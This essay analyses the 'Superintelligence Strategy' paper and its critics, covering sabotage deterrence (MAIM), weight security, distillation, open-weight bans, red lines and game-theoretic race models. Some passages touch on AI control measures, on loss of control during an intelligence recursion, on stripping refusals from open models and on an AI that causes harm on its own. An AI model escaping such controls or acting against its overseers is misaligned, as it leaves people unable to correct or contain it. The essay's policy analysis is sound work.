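Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They argue against licensing AI developers because best practice changes every year and, in their view, most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Instead, they would presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its AI to cause major harm, such as by building a weapon of mass destruction. Liability gives developers a reason to improve without the government specifying how, but it is a weak incentive against the worst cases, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

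AI security also includes controls on AIs that do research, such as cutting their network connections and having other AIs inspect their code. But "Superintelligence Strategy" calls loss of control "highly likely and the default" in a full-speed intelligence recursion, even with the best existing safeguards.

### How secret should the weights be?

Information security protects model weights and research ideas, but two of the strategy's pillars conflict over how strong it should be. MAIM requires that rival states be able to get into an AI project, while nonproliferation requires that the weights stay inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers should be able to keep out well-resourced terrorists and stop insiders who would release the weights on principle, but shouldn't try to be secure against a superpower.

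One reason is that blocking every route a superpower's spies could use might take years of extreme effort. It would also drive the Chinese researchers American companies rely on to move abroad, and might mean moving everyone else to an isolated site. The authors think these measures would also raise the risk of a maiming attack. They consider theft by a rival government less dangerous than public release, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to use a bioweapon.

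The argument about cost and talent is persuasive whatever one thinks of MAIM, but the middle level of security is harder to justify. It needs a wide gap between what terrorists can break into and what a superpower can, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI could let individuals carry out cyberattacks that only governments could manage before. Governments will get better tools too, so the gap may survive, but a developer can't easily choose a level of security that stops one but not the other when both are getting better at breaking in. And if a rival government steals the weights and fails to secure them, terrorists could get them despite the original developer's defences.

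A cleaner solution would be to prevent proliferation by guarding the weights as tightly as possible, and to preserve MAIM by leaving the buildings vulnerable. An attacker can stop a project by cutting its power or cooling, without touching the weights. But covert sabotage takes much the same access as theft, so guarding against theft could rule it out. States would then have to start with something more visible and more dangerous. Khoja's comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay also weighs against this solution, since it lists projects whose weights are harder to steal among the changes that could undermine mutual vulnerability.

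Readers who reject MAIM can ignore this problem. In their view, keeping rivals out does not reduce stability, so security is limited only by its cost. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that mutual sabotage would work, but they still think many of the paper's proposals are worth adopting, especially on nonproliferation and competitiveness. They say their organization, the think tank IAPS, recommends both principles to the US government.

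### Distillation and open weights

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation. In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web (September 2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs.

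People disagree about how much this explains. The two Republican chairmen write that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap. But distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). The paper's customer checks, designed to stop terrorists, would help here too, but a determined company can open many accounts.

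Distillation matters more for nonproliferation when the company then publishes its model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and run it without filters or customer checks, so publication removes every layer of AI security at once and can't be undone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. In their conclusion, they extend the restriction to models with advanced cyberattack skills. They accept that publishing weights has clear benefits, including for safety research, and don't oppose it in general.

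Chinese open models have probably reached the level of cyberattack capability that Superintelligence Strategy proposed to restrict. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says that stripping the model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. At that price, tracking AI chips would hardly hinder attackers. The committee also cites breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

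Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to join an agreement out of self-interest, just as the United States helped secure Russia's nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. China's interests look more mixed. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, its State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would affect terrorists in much the same way as a treaty would, even if Beijing's reasons were commercial.

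American businesses now rely on these models. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). The chairmen compare this with the spread of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and warn that removing the models later would take years and cost billions (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). They want the United States to develop its own open models. That would help the country compete, and it is consistent with the paper as long as the models stay below its red line. But if businesses choose open models because they perform nearly as well as frontier models, American developers will be under pressure to release models ever closer to that line.

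### Competing in chips, drones and law

The competitiveness pillar is meant to steer rivalry toward areas that don't threaten another state with sudden defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues put AI chips first. The West depends on Taiwan for its high-end chips, and they write that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade in double digits. China spends about as much on its own chip industry each year as the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidizes chip factories, provides in total. An invasion would therefore hurt the West more and could give China the lead. The paper recommends that governments subsidize factories at home, even at higher cost.

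Superintelligence Strategy's advice to secure the chip supply fits awkwardly with its advice to leave datacenters exposed. If vulnerability keeps the peace, a chip supply that China can cut off might seem useful. The best reply is that this vulnerability isn't mutual, since China would lose much less than the United States from a cutoff.

The paper stresses adopting military technology over inventing it. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it in the Second. Hendrycks and colleagues want a drone supply that doesn't depend on Chinese parts, and they want AI used in both cyberattacks and military command. They accept that officers may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept", so they would concentrate human approval on severe or escalatory attacks rather than require it for every small engagement. The danger is a "flash war", in which automated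 systems respond to each other's mistakes faster than people can step in. But an AI would often have to judge which attacks count as escalatory, and if it wrongly classed one as minor, no human would review it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends easier visas for AI scientists. In a survey it cites, 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties.

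For AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, Hendrycks and colleagues borrow from existing law. Much of the law depends on a person's intent, which is hard to establish for an AI, so their rules concern what the agent does:

- **Reasonable care.** It should avoid harm that a reasonable person would foresee.
- **No lying.** It may decline to answer but may not state what it knows to be false. The rule is stricter than the one for people, whose free speech is at stake and whom nobody can test so easily.
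- **Loyalty to the principal.** It should put the interests of the person it works for first and keep that person reasonably informed.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes giving each AI agent an ID that links it to a legally responsible person or company, so that anyone the agent harms knows whom to sue. It also advises against giving AIs rights for the foreseeable future, because an AI can be copied in seconds, and AIs with votes and property could soon outnumber people.

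If AI replaces much human work, the owners of datacenters may collect most of the gains. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest taxing AI services to fund rebates, but worry that a later government could withhold the money. So they also suggest giving every citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could use or rent out. People could withhold their compute as workers can now withhold their labour. A later government might try to cancel the keys too, so the scheme would depend on hardware that officials couldn't override.

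### The case for "medium control"

A table in the paper sorts positions on AI into low, medium and high control, and the authors choose the medium option every time:

| Issue | Low control | Medium control | High control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approach | Accelerate freely | MAIM, nonproliferation, competitiveness | Pause AI |
| States with weaponizable AI | All, including rogue states | Several responsible states | One, with a monopoly |
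| Government role at home | None | Testing and clearer liability | Nationalization |
| Information security | Ordinary corporate | Stops well-financed terrorists | Stops the most capable states |
| AI autonomy | Liberate AIs | No rights for now | No rights ever |
| AI behaviour | Existing law only | Spirit of the law | Refuse anything that might harm or offend |
| Historical parallel | Biological Weapons Convention | Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates | Baruch Plan |

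The last row best shows what Hendrycks and colleagues mean. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The inspectorates that fall between these two let states keep their industries but check how the states use them.

The middle position in Superintelligence Strategy is only as reasonable as the extremes the paper chose to put on either side of it. The high-control column groups people who want to pause AI with people who want one country to monopolize it, though the two groups want nearly opposite things. A government also doesn't have to choose the same column in every row. It could favour light rules for companies and still want the strongest possible protection for model weights, and based on the evidence from 2026, that combination deserves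 more attention than the table gives it.

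## Whether the threats would prevent conflict or provoke it

A threat to sabotage AI projects prevents conflict only if rivals know roughly what would trigger sabotage and believe that nothing else would. If they can't tell, they may trigger it by accident, or start preparing for an attack they think is coming anyway. Much of the dispute over MAIM is about whether governments could make the triggers clear and believable when AI advances a little every month, largely out of public view inside companies.

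### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks's example of a red line, an act that brings a response, is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. In MIRI's critique, Abecassis objects that no single step takes a country that far. Each new model speeds up its developers' research a little more, so a state can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. Rivals also can't easily single out AI research, because a model that is better at programming in general is also better at building AIs. And developers can improve a finished model considerably with further training or better tools, so a project that passed an inspection might cross the line later.

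Abecassis also thinks a recursion is about the latest possible moment to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. They also say a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. The threshold is unclear, but no rival has tested it by taking down the power grid. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has defined what a jet must do before an ally shoots it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if allies never shot at its jets.

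In both examples only the limit is vague, because everyone can recognise a blackout or a jet on the wrong side of a border. But the two governments might not even agree on whether automated research was happening. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. They expect states to clarify their limits by talking and, if that fails, through early acts of sabotage that show a rival it has gone too far.

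The distinction between AI-assisted and fully automated research has also become harder to apply. By October 2026, AI coding agents had a crucial role in AI engineering. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe this as arguably an early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle. If AIs did 90% of the work almost instantly and humans did the rest at their usual pace, research would go ten times faster without being fully autonomous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were worried about a speedup of that size. A red line at full autonomy could therefore be crossed only after most of the acceleration it is meant to prevent.

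A compulsory wait between generations of models would give rivals something more definite to watch. If American developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, a gradual process would become a series of dated steps, with time for rivals to respond at each. The rule would be a safety measure, not a threat. The wait alone would still allow four to six steps a year, so it would slow a recursion without ruling one out. Because companies use new models for research internally, China could check compliance only with spies or inspectors.

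### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies would be enough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay for AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, Arnold argues that governments can count chips and datacenters but may miss progress that comes from new algorithms or model designs. Arnold's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built with much less infrastructure than American frontier models needed and released in January 2025. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

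R1 is only partial evidence, since DeepSeek was catching up with American companies rather than overtaking them. A project that pulled far ahead of all its rivals would probably still need an enormous number of chips. But a government that judged Chinese progress by hardware alone would have underestimated it in 2025, and could do so again.

A state could also start a conflict by sabotaging a project that isn't a bid for dominance. Arnold imagines that Washington sees China stockpiling chips and sabotages the project, which turns out to be a national cloud service. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence, because few large AI projects are bids for dominance. If 5 in 100 were, and analysts classified any project correctly 90% of the time, they would catch four or five of the real bids and wrongly flag nine or ten of the other projects, so about two alarms in three would be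 false.

Spying can also raise tensions by itself. As AI Frontiers' essay points out, an agent monitoring a rival's progress looks much like one stealing it. Both states would have reason to conceal or understate their progress, and each might decide to attack before the other did.

Inspections would help with most of these problems, but MIRI's objection that using threats to secure them is circular still applies. Abecassis sees one way to avoid the circularity, which is to threaten something easier to find, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He thinks this would be unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and warns that any transparency they conceded under pressure would need the closest scrutiny.

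Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push states toward early or mistaken attacks even if nobody had proposed a deterrence regime. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer open war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They think MAIM makes this less likely because it gives states milder options and a reason to negotiate.

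States fear their rivals' AI projects even without MAIM, but a doctrine can make that fear more dangerous. A government that has announced it will sabotage threatening projects, and has trained people to do it, can act more quickly on a false alarm. Its rivals know this and watch it more nervously. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Verification is the best answer to that warning, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to come only after deterrence has given states a reason to accept it, so the early years would be the most dangerous.

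### Could sabotage start a war?

A state that attacks a rival's AI project also has to consider how the rival might respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a datacenter would probably be worse. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

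This is awkward for Hendrycks and Khoja, who use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines work. If the threat has protected the power grid, it may also protect datacenters and the power stations that supply them. A defender of MAIM could answer that covertly corrupting a training run falls far below any threshold for nuclear retaliation. That seems right, but such damage is also the easiest for a developer to undo.

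Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that even the racing state's allies would have reason to object to it, because they too would suffer if that state lost control of its AI. They expect norms to adjust, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

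The self-defence argument is persuasive if a rival is making such a bid. But a company training a better coding assistant might look much the same from abroad, and attacking it would be aggression. The justification therefore depends on the intelligence that Arnold considers unreliable.

Whether states would go as far as war is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues observe that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars before, but they add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attack, they also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that seems harmless. On the other hand, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might produce the same resolve. The United States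 and China also already have Taiwan and its chip factories to fight over.

Delaney puts numbers on the whole sequence:

- a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence;
- a 60% chance that China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months;
- a 60% chance that Washington then backs down and does not risk a world war.

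Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are personal judgments, and the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. The exercise is still useful because it separates questions that people often argue about together. For example, someone could agree with Hendrycks about China's fears and still think the United States would retaliate.

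In his first number, Delaney allows for China's awareness to grow in the coming years. At present, he notes, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that China is not obviously acting in public as if it were racing to build it. Deterrence works only if Beijing takes superintelligence seriously, so Delaney lists raising China's concern about a race among the policies that follow from favouring MAIM. But Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. If Chinese leaders became convinced that superintelligence was coming, they might choose restraint or sabotage, but they might also start a crash programme.

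### Why a shared catastrophe may not stop a race

One might hope that the danger of losing control would restrain both sides without any sabotage. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a game-theoretic model to argue that it would not. The model's benchmark is a nuclear first strike. Let V be what the attacker gains if the strike succeeds, I the cost of launching it, D the cost of the catastrophe if it fails and the victim retaliates, and *p* the chance that it succeeds. Holding back is worth 0, so striking pays only if V is greater than

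V* = (I + (1 − *p*)D) / *p*.

Suppose I = 10 and D = 100. V* is about 22 if the strike's chance of success, *p*, is 90%, and 1,000 if it is 10%. Missiles that survive a first strike lower *p*, and a more destructive war raises D. Both changes raise V* and so make attacking less worthwhile.

For the AI race, *p* becomes the chance that the AI stays under control, and D the harm to each country if it doesn't. The state that deploys first can expect *p*V − (1 − *p*)D − I, as in the nuclear case. But waiting no longer yields 0, because the rival then deploys with the same risk, and the waiting state can expect −(1 − *p*)D. The expected harm is the same either way, so it cancels out, and deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/*p*. With a 10% chance of control, that threshold is 100 instead of 1,000, however large D is.

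If the prize is worth 500, deploying first returns 50 − 90 − 10 = −50 and waiting returns −90, so a rational state deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 100 to 1,000, and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

MAIM never relied on retaliation, so it isn't refuted by the missing second strike that makes an AI race so dangerous here. The result assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys, and MAIM is meant to change that through sabotage. If each side can stop the other's project with probability *q*, and a stopped project leaves nobody with superintelligence, the threshold in the model becomes I/(*p*(1 − *q*)). With *q* at 90%, it rises from 100 back to 1,000.

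D still cancels out for the leader, so only the reliability of sabotage deters the leader. But D does matter to the state that is behind, which expects to lose 90 if it does nothing and so has a strong reason to attack before its rival deploys. In this extended version, the risk of catastrophe makes sabotage more likely without making the leader more cautious.

Transparency has mixed effects in Tan's account. A leader that can verify its rival is far behind can stop and work on safety, but a laggard that sees its rival has almost finished may rush to deploy an unsafe AI in self-defence. Tan therefore wants states to combine verification with an agreement to share the prize. If the loser were guaranteed 40%, the threshold for deploying would be five times higher, and an even split would remove any advantage in going first.

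### The alternatives to MAIM

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion because they assume that restraint reduces the risk. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses development to make it safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss in a winner-takes-all contest is worth 0, and losing control is worth −C.

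For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires, the formulas give two thresholds for C, which is how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each wants to match the other's choice. A government that thinks losing control is twice as bad as winning is good should therefore prefer a mutual moratorium, if it can trust its rival to pause.

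That is the best argument for a moratorium, because it appeals only to self-interest. But the states may still not trust each other, and if one is well ahead, the other may race while the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues count Superintelligence Strategy among the proposals that could help states coordinate on a pause. MAIM and a moratorium are compatible in this respect, since the threat of sabotage could enforce a ban that neither side would otherwise trust.

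MIRI's Abecassis would place the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large datacenters. This is the most direct solution to the problems of red lines and visibility. A chip factory is huge and takes years to build, and rivals can know it exists without judging how capable a model is. They would also have far more time to respond than if they waited for automated researchers.

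Abecassis accepts that this would delay other benefits of advanced AI. The drawbacks have grown since he wrote in April 2025, because companies have kept building datacenters and governments would now have to restrict existing capacity. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, so controls on chips would not work forever.

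The RAND proposals don't try to stop any country's AI development. Besides mutual promises and hardening, Mazarr wants better intelligence-gathering, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and protection for society as a whole. The strongest argument for this approach is that the first serious dangers may be separate incidents, such as a terrorist's pathogen or an AI that causes harm on its own. Bombing Chinese datacenters would do little about those, but stronger defences and cooperation against bioterrorism would help. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and that states could again be tempted to strike if there is a single sudden threshold.

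The "AGI Rideout" strategy of Frelinger and Mueller calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on a forecast, since such defences would be useful whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or 2040. Both RAND strategies are weakest against a recursion that goes wrong in another country. Neither a resilient United States nor a resilient China could do much to stop a reckless project in the other country.

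A more defiant option, described by Wildeford and Delaney, is for the United States to concede nothing and combine the threat of massive retaliation with hardening and secrecy about its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, which might allow Washington to make the world more liberal and democratic. Delaney suggests that supporters of this course also try to convince China that the United States doesn't plan to crush it. But the policy wouldn't make the AI itself controllable, and if it succeeded, no other state could stop an American project that was going wrong.

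States could also share what they learn about AI safety, whichever strategy they chose. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues see a similar incentive now, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing requires no red line and little trust, but somebody must still solve the safety problem in time, and a race would leave less time to do so.
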